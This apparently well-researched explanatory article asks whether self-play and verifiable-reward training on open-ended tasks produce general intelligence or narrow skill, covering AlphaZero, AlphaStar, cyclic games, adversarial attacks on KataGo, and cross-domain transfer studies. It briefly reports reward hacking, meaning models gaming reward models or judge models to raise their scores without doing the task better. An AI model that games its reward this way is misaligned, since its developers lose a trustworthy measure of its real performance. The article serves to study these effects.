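# Which open-ended tasks could train general intelligence, and which only produce narrow skill

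## What is being asked, and what would count as general?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries things and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and a training program adjusts it to do more of what scored well. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system learns by competing with copies of itself or by setting problems for them. Self-play produced AI's best-known successes in board games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started from random moves and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, given only the rules. A separate copy was trained for each game and could do nothing else. A narrow maximiser is a system like this, which scores very high on one task but has no skill that carries over to others.

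General intelligence has no agreed definition. AI researchers mostly use the term (often as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI) for competence across roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including tasks new to the system. Whether reinforcement learning can produce it may depend on the choice of tasks. A game of Go ends, and a computer can count the result. But much of the work people care about, such as speeding up a program or writing a novel, is open-ended, meaning that it has no natural finish and no single right answer.

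### A dispute over a novel

In a 2023 online discussion of the economist Tyler Cowen's views on AI risk, one participant said that a lot of future progress might come from self-play on open-ended problems. Another asked which problems would work. The questioner pointed out that Go works because a computer can simulate a game quickly, score it easily and pit copies of a program against each other. Nobody has an algorithm that could score successive drafts of *The Winds of Winter*, George R. R. Martin's long-delayed fantasy novel, so nobody can train a system this way to write a better version than his. The questioner wanted an example of a task that would foster general intelligence rather than a "local maximizer" specialised to one problem.

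The same person predicted that a language model about as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would become very good at chess if it were connected to a chess program and rewarded for winning. Its score on the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, would not improve, because learning chess would not add to its general understanding of the world.

The most concrete answer was programming. Existing software is full of waste, and a company could extract small problems from it, such as making a function faster, given recorded examples of other code calling it. A computer can measure running time and code size, and check that the output stays the same. Other tasks on the list were fixing a bug without breaking anything else, finding a security hole and writing an attack that uses it, and deciding whether two functions always give the same result, with a counterexample if they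 do not. That last task also helps to mark the others, since a faster function must still return the same answers.

The person who proposed this guessed that there was an 80% chance that turning a field of engineering into a self-playable game would give superhuman ability in that field, and an 18% chance that it would give ability equal to the best humans'. Both guesses concern ability inside the field, so they don't help answer the question about the law exam. The proposer also granted that the method is poorly suited to tasks that rest on human judgement, such as deciding whether a book is good, because feedback on them is slow and expensive.

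A third participant disputed the standard itself, arguing that a system that can do a very large number of scorable tasks is already general, even if it doesn't write better than Martin. Driving, construction, logistics and software all have measurable results, the participant argued, and a machine able to do all of them could build copies of itself. The same participant suggested scoring generality directly. A system would learn a hundred games, then earn most of its points for how well it played the hundred-and-first on its first try. Another test would be whether a system that has handled fine wire with a robot arm and passed electronics exams can build a working circuit in simulation on its first attempt. The questioner was doubtful, saying that attempts at general game-playing agents had not gone well and that more data might not change this.

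### Scoring, transfer and necessity

The participants disagreed so thoroughly partly because they were answering different questions.

Training of this kind needs a great many attempts, each with a score, so it matters in practice whether a program can score the task easily. In August 2024, companies tuned their chatbots mainly with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers human raters would like. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, wrote that month that its score was "just a vibe check", a stand-in for actually solving the problem, and that training against it for too long teaches the model to game it. He thought nobody had yet convincingly achieved reinforcement learning with a real objective, at scale and in an open domain, with a language model. Within months, laboratories were training language models on mathematics and code that a program could mark. Karpathy's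 own examples, summarising an article and answering a slightly ambiguous question, still lack the answer keys that those subjects have.

Training on one task can make a system better at others, which is called transfer. How much a task transfers is separate from how easily it can be scored. Chess can be scored perfectly, but AlphaZero's skill at it did not transfer to anything else. A task that is hard to score could still teach a great deal. Anyone who learned to write a good long novel would presumably have learned something about people, about planning, and about keeping hundreds of facts consistent. That is a reason to look for a way to score fiction.

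The participants in the 2023 argument used the novel as an example both of a task that nobody could train on and of something a general system ought to be able to do, but they never distinguished the two. If transfer is wide enough, a system could learn to write well without being rewarded for writing, much as people do mathematics although evolution never selected them for it. The third participant was right that outdoing a celebrated novelist at his own book is too strict a standard for generality, since nearly every human would fail it. Writing is still relevant, because a system that could do only what a program can grade would be missing a large share of what people do at work.

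Generality also comes in degrees. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a learning algorithm that can master any board game, which is neither fully narrow nor fully general. The word "general" tends to blur the difference between a training method and the player it produces. AlphaZero's training method was fairly general, since the same procedure worked for several games, but the resulting player was not.

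### How a reward changes a language model

In reinforcement learning, the environment is the task, including its rules and scoring, as presented to the system in training. The policy is whatever the system uses to choose its next action. In Go, an action is a move. A language model's action is to write the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible next token given the text so far. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them.

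Before this training starts, a language model has usually been trained to predict text, using a large part of what people have written. The result is called a base model. It can already produce a plausible attempt at most things that people write down, and may get a hard mathematics problem right one time in four.

One common method of reinforcement learning for language models compares several attempts at the same prompt. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimization, in 2024. For example, the model might write eight attempts at a problem with a known answer, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program then gives each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. A verifiable reward is a score like this, which a program computes from rules, a known answer, a test or a proof checker, without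 anyone's judgement.

Say that two of the eight are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The training program subtracts the mean from each attempt's own reward, and the difference is that attempt's advantage:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The program then changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens of the two correct attempts more probable and those of the six wrong ones less probable, with larger advantages, positive or negative, having a stronger effect. The advantages sum to zero, since 2 × 0.75 and 6 × 0.25 both equal 1.5. Many versions also divide them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is about 0.43 here, giving roughly +1.73 and −0.58. The program usually limits how much a single update can change the model. It then repeats the procedure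 with other prompts, many thousands of times.

If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power), so most of the computing used on that problem is wasted. If the model solves it one time in four, the chance of eight failures drops to about 10%. The tasks therefore must be near the limit of what the model can already do, and get harder as it improves.

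The credit is also crude, because the basic method gives every token in a correct attempt the same +0.75, including the tokens of a blunder that happened not to affect the answer. Over many attempts, steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely and the others less likely, but any single update is quite noisy.

This procedure isn't specific to mathematics. The number could come from a test suite for code, the result of a game, or someone's opinion of a short story. Transfer between tasks is possible because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes the model more likely to check its algebra also changes parameters it uses to draft contracts and plan journeys, and could make it better or worse at those tasks or have no effect. AlphaZero's network had no other abilities that an update could affect, so its narrowness is weaker evidence about language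 models than it first appears.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked more broadly how many environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence at all. Each possible setting of a network's parameters can be pictured as a point on a landscape, where height is the error on the training task and training moves downhill in small steps. What an environment produces then depends on how much lower the generally intelligent settings lie than all the rest, and on whether the ground slopes towards them from where training begins. Training could miss those settings even if they were the lowest, because a series of narrow tricks might give a steeper descent at each step and lead the network into a hollow with no downhill way out.

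Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments offer a good route to general intelligence and give a large advantage to systems that reach it. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones made up of many separate tasks. Designers would then need to find specific features that keep a system from settling into specialised skill. Ngo mentioned realistic simulations, certain kinds of human feedback, and groups of agents whose competition keeps generating new challenges. He did not claim to know which hypothesis is true, but he thought the hard paths hypothesis plausible enough to expect AGI later than he otherwise would have.

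His main evidence was the field's history. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, but then a machine without general intelligence won at it. Much the same happened with Go and with StarCraft, a real-time video game of war and resource management. Each task needed less general ability than people had supposed. The reason is structural, because every reward measures performance on a specific task, and no one has a principled way to reward a system for doing well on unlimited tasks it has not seen. Regularisation techniques discourage a network from memorising its training examples, which helps it with new examples of the same kind. Ngo was unsure how far these techniques help with the much larger step to a different kind of task.

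Human existence proves that an environment can produce general intelligence, but it is very little evidence of how common such environments are. One objection is that the ancestral environment produced mathematicians even though nobody designed it to, so suitable environments may be common. Ngo's anthropic reply was that any creatures able to wonder where general intelligence came from will find that their own past was sufficient for it, whether one environment in ten would work or one in a billion.

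To get around this, Ngo proposed imagining that other species had as many neurons as humans, without the extra weight or energy use, and a hundred million years to evolve with their bodies fixed. He expected most to become cleverer at what they already do, but few to reach advanced mathematics, because many animals live too much alone to need language or lack the hands to benefit from tools. Human ancestors had large groups, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and capable voices, and any of these might have been necessary. The thought experiment supports the hard paths hypothesis only to the extent that one shares his guess about the outcome. Ngo also conceded that it does not fully avoid the anthropic problem, since our relatives share much of our evolutionary history.

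AI developers have an advantage over evolution because they can choose the environment on purpose. For example, they can give a system the whole written language at the start. Ngo accepted this but doubted that it would cover everything. Flexible tool use is hard to simulate, and teaching a system to invent scientific theories might take thousands or millions of sample theories. He thought assembling those might be feasible but would slow the work considerably.

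One of the critics' two objections was that a lack of environments was not what held the field back. Progress on Go had not been delayed by the lack of a simulator, and in 2020 no single system could yet master all the available Atari games. Ngo answered that this shows only that researchers had not exhausted the tasks they had, not that those tasks lead to general intelligence. He asked whether anyone would know what to apply the technology to if the field had ten thousand times the computing power and algorithms ten years more advanced.

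GPT-3 was the harder case for Ngo. OpenAI released this language model in 2020 after training it only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and write passable prose. One critic argued that written language had already supplied the system with human concepts, and that its remaining weakness lay in its architecture. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had moved him towards thinking that the environment matters less than he had supposed, but he still saw a parallel with chess. GPT-3 handled language very well but arguably couldn't reason. He took this as evidence, though weaker than the evidence from board games, that doing well at the training task is not sufficient for general intelligence. Progress from training on text prediction might level off before a system learned to reason.

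Evidence since then partly supports both sides. Language models now reason far better than GPT-3 did, and their breadth still comes largely from predicting text, as Ngo's critics would have expected. But developers got much of the improvement in reasoning by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which suggests that the choice of further tasks mattered a good deal. The starting point has also changed. AlphaZero started from random weights, whereas a language model already has broad competence when its reinforcement learning begins, so the task only has to extend that competence, or at least avoid damaging it, rather than create generality from nothing.

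### A working test

Some formal measures of general intelligence average a system's performance over all computable environments, but no one can calculate them in practice. The working test of generality is whether a model measurably improves on tasks unlike those it trained on. Judging a training task, and not only the finished model, requires testing the same model before and after training, using tasks that played no part in it. If a model scores 70% on a law exam both before and after a month of chess training, the model is broad, but it was already broad before the training, and the chess taught it nothing about law.

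Test tasks can differ from the training tasks to varying degrees. If a model trained on algebra can solve new algebra problems, it did not just memorise its answers, which is necessary for generality but weak evidence of it. Improvement in physics would be stronger evidence, though both subjects reward careful calculation, and improvement in reading contracts would be far stronger. A real gain in scores can still mislead, because a model that has only learned to finish its answers in the required format will score higher on any exam with that format without understanding the subject any better. Evaluations should also measure losses, because a model may get better at physics and worse at conversation in the same training run.

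The hundred-and-first game from the 2023 argument could serve as such a test, as long as it plays no part in training. Once developers keep whichever systems do best on it, they are selecting for that game too, and they need a hundred-and-second. The questioner's prediction about chess is easier to test because it names both a training task and an exam far removed from it. Anyone with a language model and a chess program can run the training and compare exam scores with and without it.

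## What must a task provide before a system can learn it by self-play?

AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself, so its training shows what self-play needs from a task. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop, in which a neural network suggests moves, a search improves on the suggestions, the result of the game labels every position, and a training program adjusts the network to match the improved suggestions and the results. Unlike most other tasks, board games supply what each step needs with almost no effort.

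### AlphaZero's loop

The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move, which is a guess about which moves are worth considering. It also outputs a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw, that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network's parameters are random at the start of training, so both outputs are initially useless.

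Before each move, the program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search. In training, it ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation plays moves forward on an internal board until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates the game's result from that position. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good estimates so far, or that it has rarely tried.

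The program then counts how often the search chose each move. For example, the network might give three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search might find that the first move loses a piece. The 800 simulations could then choose the moves 200, 560 and 40 times, giving shares of 25%, 70% and 5%. These shares are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities because the search considers later moves.

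The program plays both sides until the game ends, picking each move at random in proportion to the search's shares. The rules determine the result, which the program attaches to every position in the game. A game of 80 moves therefore gives 80 training examples, each containing a position, its shares, and the final result.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its error on these examples:

error = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

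In the first term, z is the actual result and v is the network's estimate. If the network gave a position +0.2 and the player lost, this term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. In the second term, πₐ is the search's share for move a and pₐ is the network's probability for it, and the sum runs over all moves. This term is smallest when the two sets of numbers match. The last term discourages very large parameters, where θ stands for the parameters and c is a small constant. The adjusted network plays the next games, so the search starts from better guesses and produces better shares to learn from.

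Labelling every position with the final result is crude, since a player who reaches a winning position and then blunders has that position labelled −1 too. But the search also gives the network a separate target for each move, which is much more detailed feedback than the single score per attempt language models get in the basic method described earlier. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

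### What the loop takes from the task

The search needs exact rules because it looks ahead by working out what position follows each move, without playing that move in a real game. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. Nobody has rules like these for a negotiation or a laboratory experiment. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of each game for the search, but the real rules still determined the results of its training games.

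The simulation also has to be fast. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 per second, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. Played one after another at an hour each, those games would take about 5,000 years. The board can also be reset immediately, and losing a game does no damage.

Every game needs a result that nobody can dispute, since all the labels depend on it. Even in board games the designers had to make some decisions. Silver and colleagues declared chess and shogi games drawn if they went on too long, and scored Go with a formal set of rules written for computers. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides.)

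Finally, the opponent has to improve along with the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain why in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), using Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. Under the Elo model, a player has a 50% chance of beating an equal and about a 99% chance of beating someone rated 800 points lower. A small gain in skill changes the chance of winning, p, by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 against the equal but only about 0.01 against the weaker player. The change is therefore about 25 times smaller against the weaker player, which makes the gain harder to detect. Self-play supplies opponents of the right strength automatically, because a copy of the current player is always a close match.

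### Going in circles

Self-play can fail even on a task that meets all of these conditions. Rock-paper-scissors has exact rules, takes almost no time to simulate, gives a clear result and lets a player face a copy of itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the company's StarCraft program, uses the game to show what can go wrong. If a system mostly plays rock, training against a copy of itself teaches it to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version beats the one before, but the system ends up where it started.

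Balduzzi and colleagues trace this failure to an assumption behind self-play, that a player who beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in a transitive game, where every player has a rating and the result of any match is the difference between the two ratings:

result of A against B = rating of A − rating of B

In a cyclic game, each player's results against all the others average to zero, so wins against some players are offset by losses to others and no player is better overall. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

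Suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Each player's rating is its average result, counting a 0 for playing itself. A gets (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B gets 0 and C gets −1. From the ratings alone, A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1 and A should beat C by 2. Subtracting these from the actual results leaves a cyclic margin of 3 for A over B, B over C and C over A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The game does reward skill, since A is better than C on average, but self-play that starts at C will move to B, then to A, and then back to C, because C beats A. If the cyclic margin were 1 instead of 3, A would beat C and self-play would stop at A, the best player.

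Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two related games, Colonel Blotto and Differentiable Lotto. In Blotto, two players each divide 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 5-5-0 beats 4-3-3, which beats 6-2-2, which beats 5-5-0. With the same amount of computing, self-play did worse in both games than three methods that trained new players against a whole population of earlier ones. The best method trained each useful player against the opponents it already beat or tied with, which kept different styles from merging. The comparison was a little unfair because self-play entered only its final player, while the other methods entered populations. When the researchers also included self-play's earlier versions, it slightly outperformed two of the three methods in Blotto but was still last in Lotto.

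### Why real games are easier

Self-play nevertheless works very well in Go. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. The games people like to play have roughly the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that skill level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle because many styles counter one another. It narrows again towards the top because skill matters more than style among the best players.

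The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2 to the power of 1,000 strategies. In their construction, each player encodes its strategy in the order of its early stones, which it places on its own half of the board. Half the board has 180 points, so the order can carry about 1,000 bits of information. The players then read each other's codes, look up a prearranged result and play to produce it, with one of them resigning if necessary. The prearranged results can be anything, so they can form an enormous cycle. People would hardly ever play like this, but a learning system could wander among equally unhelpful weak strategies.

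A large enough group of opponents prevents this. If the group includes every style at one level, a new player who beats all of them must belong to a higher level. In experiments on simplified versions of real games, with about 1,000 sampled strategies per game, training against small groups kept cycling between strategies. Above a critical group size, which depended on the game, training reached the best strategy in almost every case. A system also needs fewer opponents if it starts at a higher level, where there are fewer styles. AlphaZero's search probably helped in this way, because looking ahead rules out many bad strategies from the start.

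The proof establishes that long cycles exist at middle skill levels, but not that games narrow at the top. The evidence for narrowing comes from sampled strategies, and for Go the board was only three by three. Other tasks may not have the same shape. People keep playing a game partly because practice makes them better at it, so the games on which researchers tried self-play had already been selected partly for rewarding practice. Blotto, which theorists invented for study, lacked this shape, since the number of strategies a player needs to mix kept growing with skill. Bargaining and politics might be more like Blotto than chess.

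### AlphaStar's league

The war game StarCraft II is more like rock-paper-scissors than Go is, because each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. Players also see only part of the map and take thousands of actions before they learn who won. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar handled these difficulties by training a league of players with different roles.

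The main agents trained to beat every other player. They played against themselves and saved versions of other players, playing more often against those they struggled to beat. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents and trained to exploit their weaknesses. League exploiters trained to exploit weaknesses that the whole league shared. The program regularly reset the exploiters to their starting point so that they would find new weaknesses. An exploiter could be a poor player in general and still provide useful practice against a single awkward attack.

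DeepMind trained twelve players at a time for 44 days and saved almost 900 versions. The final main agents rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In smaller tests on one map, a player trained by plain self-play reached 1,519 Elo points, almost as high as the 1,540 reached by a player that also practised against old versions. But the first player's worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the second player, so it had forgotten how to beat some of them. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, gave exploiters specific goals and found that they became much better at spotting weaknesses.

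Before the league began self-play, AlphaStar learned to imitate recorded human games, which already put it above 84% of players. During self-play, the training penalised it for moving too far from what it had learned from people. In the smaller tests, a version with no human data reached 149 points on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. A beginner who moves at random in StarCraft will almost never build a working air force, so the reward has almost nothing to reinforce. Self-play therefore also requires a system to sometimes do something worth rewarding, either by luck or because it has learned from examples.

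### Superhuman and narrow

AlphaZero used almost the same training settings for chess, shogi and Go, but it produced a separate player for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that being both general and strong is possible, which is true of the training method but not of the individual players. Each network started from random parameters, so nothing learned in chess could help with shogi. The chess network takes an eight-by-eight board and chooses among 4,672 moves, while the Go network takes a nineteen-by-nineteen board and chooses among 362, so a Go position doesn't even fit into the chess network. AlphaStar was narrower in one respect, because it used a different network for each of StarCraft's three races.

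Skill can be uneven even within a single game. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It usually led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

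The attacker is a bad Go player that amateurs can beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This creates a cycle that includes one of the strongest players in the world. Wang and colleagues contrast this with the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The spinning-top theory can accommodate some of this, since its looser version ranks whole groups of strategies and allows a single strategy to lose to one from a lower-ranked group. But the theory gives little reason to expect a player near the top to be safe from weak opponents.

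*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the updated program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 92% of games against it with a slight variation on the same attack. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist an attacker and the attacker learned to get around the defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, still won 81% of games, even when that program searched well beyond what it needed for superhuman play. The third repair was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks.

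The repairs blocked known attacks and made some new ones less reliable when the program searched more deeply. But KataGo never seems to have learned the general idea of a ring, which amateurs pick up easily. Since the weakness appeared in different types of network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, though they did not test this directly. A program that plays only against itself may never see the positions that would expose a mistake, because its opponent makes the same mistake. The result of a Go game is as reliable as a score can be, but it could correct KataGo's mistakes only in positions that came up in training.

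### Scores from other kinds of task

Other training methods need less from a task than AlphaZero's did. AlphaStar learned without searching a tree of moves, and a language model that writes eight answers to a mathematics problem needs no opponent. Every method still needs a great many scores, and the table compares their sources. "Delay" means the time between finishing an attempt and getting its score. For games and simulators, it also includes the time needed to play.

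| Type of task | Source of the score | Cost | Delay | Reliability | Does self-play make the task harder as the system improves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Very low per game | Seconds on fast hardware | Exact | Yes, because the opponent is a copy of the learner |
| Problems with exact answers | Comparison with a known answer | Very low, once someone has written the problem | Almost none | High, though bad reasoning can reach a right answer | No, unless the system also writes new problems |
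| Formal proofs | A proof checker | Low | Seconds to minutes | Near exact, if the formal statement expresses the intended theorem | No, unless the system also proposes statements to prove |
| Code with tests or running time | Running the program | Low to moderate | Seconds to hours | Limited by what the tests cover; timings vary | Partly, if one copy writes tests or bugs for another |
| Simulators | The state of the simulated world | Low to high, depending on detail | Seconds to hours | Exact inside the simulator, uncertain outside it | Yes, if copies compete; otherwise designers must vary the world |
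| Prediction of existing text | The word that actually comes next | Very low per word | Almost none | Exact about what the author wrote, with no check that it is true or good | No, because the text is fixed |
| Real-world outcomes | Measurements such as sales or laboratory results | Usually high | Days to years | Real but noisy, and luck may matter more than skill | Only where rivals compete, and nobody can reset the world |
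| Human or model judgement | A person's or a judge model's opinion | High for people, low for models | Minutes to days for people, seconds for models | Judges disagree and a system can learn to exploit them | Partly; two attempts can compete, but only as far as the judge can tell them apart |

The scores in the table that are reliable and easy to compute mostly come from tasks with no opponent. A proof checker is as strict as the rules of chess, but it doesn't produce a harder theorem once a system has proved the last one. Researchers have tried to provide this increasing difficulty by having one copy of a model set problems for another, and by having language models play text games against each other. With either approach, they have to watch for cycles, in which a problem that defeats the current solver may be one that an earlier version solved easily.

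The programming tasks from the 2023 argument do fairly well by these standards, but it is hard to check that a faster function always gives the same results as the original. If the recorded examples never include an empty list, a version that crashes on one will still pass. A system that searches for faster functions will sometimes find this kind of gap, much as the attacker found the gap in KataGo's play. A second copy of the system can search for inputs that break the new function, which improves the test and gives the first copy an opponent.

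### Two drafts of a novel

Self-play requires a way to decide who has won. In Go, the rules determine both which moves are legal and who wins. A program that writes novels could also play against itself, with two copies each writing a version of the same chapter and training favouring the winner. The copies would stay evenly matched as they improved, as in Go. But almost any text is a legal chapter, and no rule determines which chapter wins, so a person or a judge model has to decide.

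Comparing drafts by majority vote can also create cycles, even when each reader's ranking is consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three drafts A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A program that kept rewriting to win the next vote could cycle through these drafts forever. Using a single judge with a fixed scale would remove the cycle, but that judge's taste would then define a good novel. The judge would take the place of the rules, and training would reward whatever the judge prefers, even when the judge is mistaken.

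## Does training on problems with checkable answers improve other abilities?

A program can grade mathematics and code, but it can't choose between two drafts of a chapter. Researchers call training a model on such automatic grades reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known published example, in which DeepSeek used this method to greatly improve a language model's mathematics and programming. Several groups have since trained models on one checkable subject and tested them on others.

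### What the program checks

DeepSeek started from a base model with 671 billion parameters, which had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. At each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and the training program compared the attempts within each group, as described earlier. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million attempts. The reward for each attempt had two equally weighted parts:

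reward = accuracy + format

In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, so a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. In competition programming, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned the format part of the reward by placing its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Its answers grew much longer during training. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although the training did not directly reward either habit.

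This reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out can earn as much as a sound derivation. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. On school-level word problems, a model trained with verifiable rewards reached at least one correct answer through correct reasoning for 23 of the 25 hard problems it solved. On the AIME, only four of six such problems met this standard.

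R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's scores. DeepSeek did not use a judge model to assess the reasoning, because it had found that long training against one leads to reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system raises its score without doing the task better.

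### Gains in other subjects

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of more than 100 programs that generate exercises and check the answers. They trained a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family on one category of exercise at a time. Training on algorithmic exercises raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on logic raised its score on graph problems from 20% to 29%. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 published pairs of training and test categories. The three losses were all under 2.5 points, and two were on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids.

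A model trained on games and puzzles soon stopped improving at the games, but its algebra score rose by 22 points. It can't have carried over much skill at games, so it probably learned something useful for both games and algebra, such as working through problems in order or giving answers in the expected form.

Stojanovski and colleagues then trained two models on generated mathematics problems and tested them on standard benchmarks from other researchers. The Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, but a Meta Llama model of about the same size rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, both gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

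Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They took 3,000 problems from each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code does without running it). They trained separate versions of two Qwen base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each subject and on all 18,000 problems together. They continued each run until its scores levelled off, so that learning to follow the instructions would not decide the comparison.

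Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from another subject, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included them. Easier mathematics and coding tests gained much more from training on other subjects than the AIME or competition programming did. The model trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better, so the subjects seemed to interfere with one another very little.

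Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because base models have already seen a lot of mathematics, code and science. Training on other subjects can then help the model use what it already knows, but it has to learn less familiar subjects from problems in those subjects. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not measure how much of each subject the base models had seen. The science reward is also a weaker check than the others, because it relies on a small model to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer.

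They then did larger training runs on up to 92,000 problems from all six subjects. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 39% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. A model of the same size from another group, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1%. Broad training helped much less outside the six subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model came third out of four on a test of following precise instructions and second on a mixed set of new tasks. The 32-billion-parameter version came first on both, but by only 0.2 points on instructions.

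### Losses, and differences between directions

Training on one subject can also lower scores in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems. One was a base model, and the other had already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples.

| Test | Base model, before and after (%) | Instruction-following model, before and after (%) |
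|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 56.4 → 76.0 | 69.0 → 72.6 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number with given numbers) | 1.1 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 35.3 |
| Knights and knaves (working out who is lying) | 17.9 → 26.7 | 10.1 → 25.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3 → 21.5 | 31.5 → 29.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 70.1 → 82.0 | 82.9 → 78.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.8 → 39.2 | 62.8 → 53.6 |

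Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and hurts coding. The base model's average on the two puzzle tests rose from 9% to 24%, and its coding average fell from 67% to 61%. But it gained 12 points on HumanEval and lost 26 on MBPP, although both tests ask for short programs. The researchers included three worked examples with each MBPP question and none with the HumanEval questions. Guo and colleagues report that worked examples consistently make DeepSeek-R1 do worse, so the examples may account for some of the loss on MBPP. But the instruction-following model scored lower on both coding tests after training, so the examples may not explain all of the loss.

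The base model improved greatly on zebra puzzles, but the other version started at 31.5% and fell slightly. The base model started at 0.3%, probably because it wasn't producing answers that the marking program could read, so much of its gain may only reflect better formatting. Knights and knaves puzzles are better evidence because both versions improved on them.

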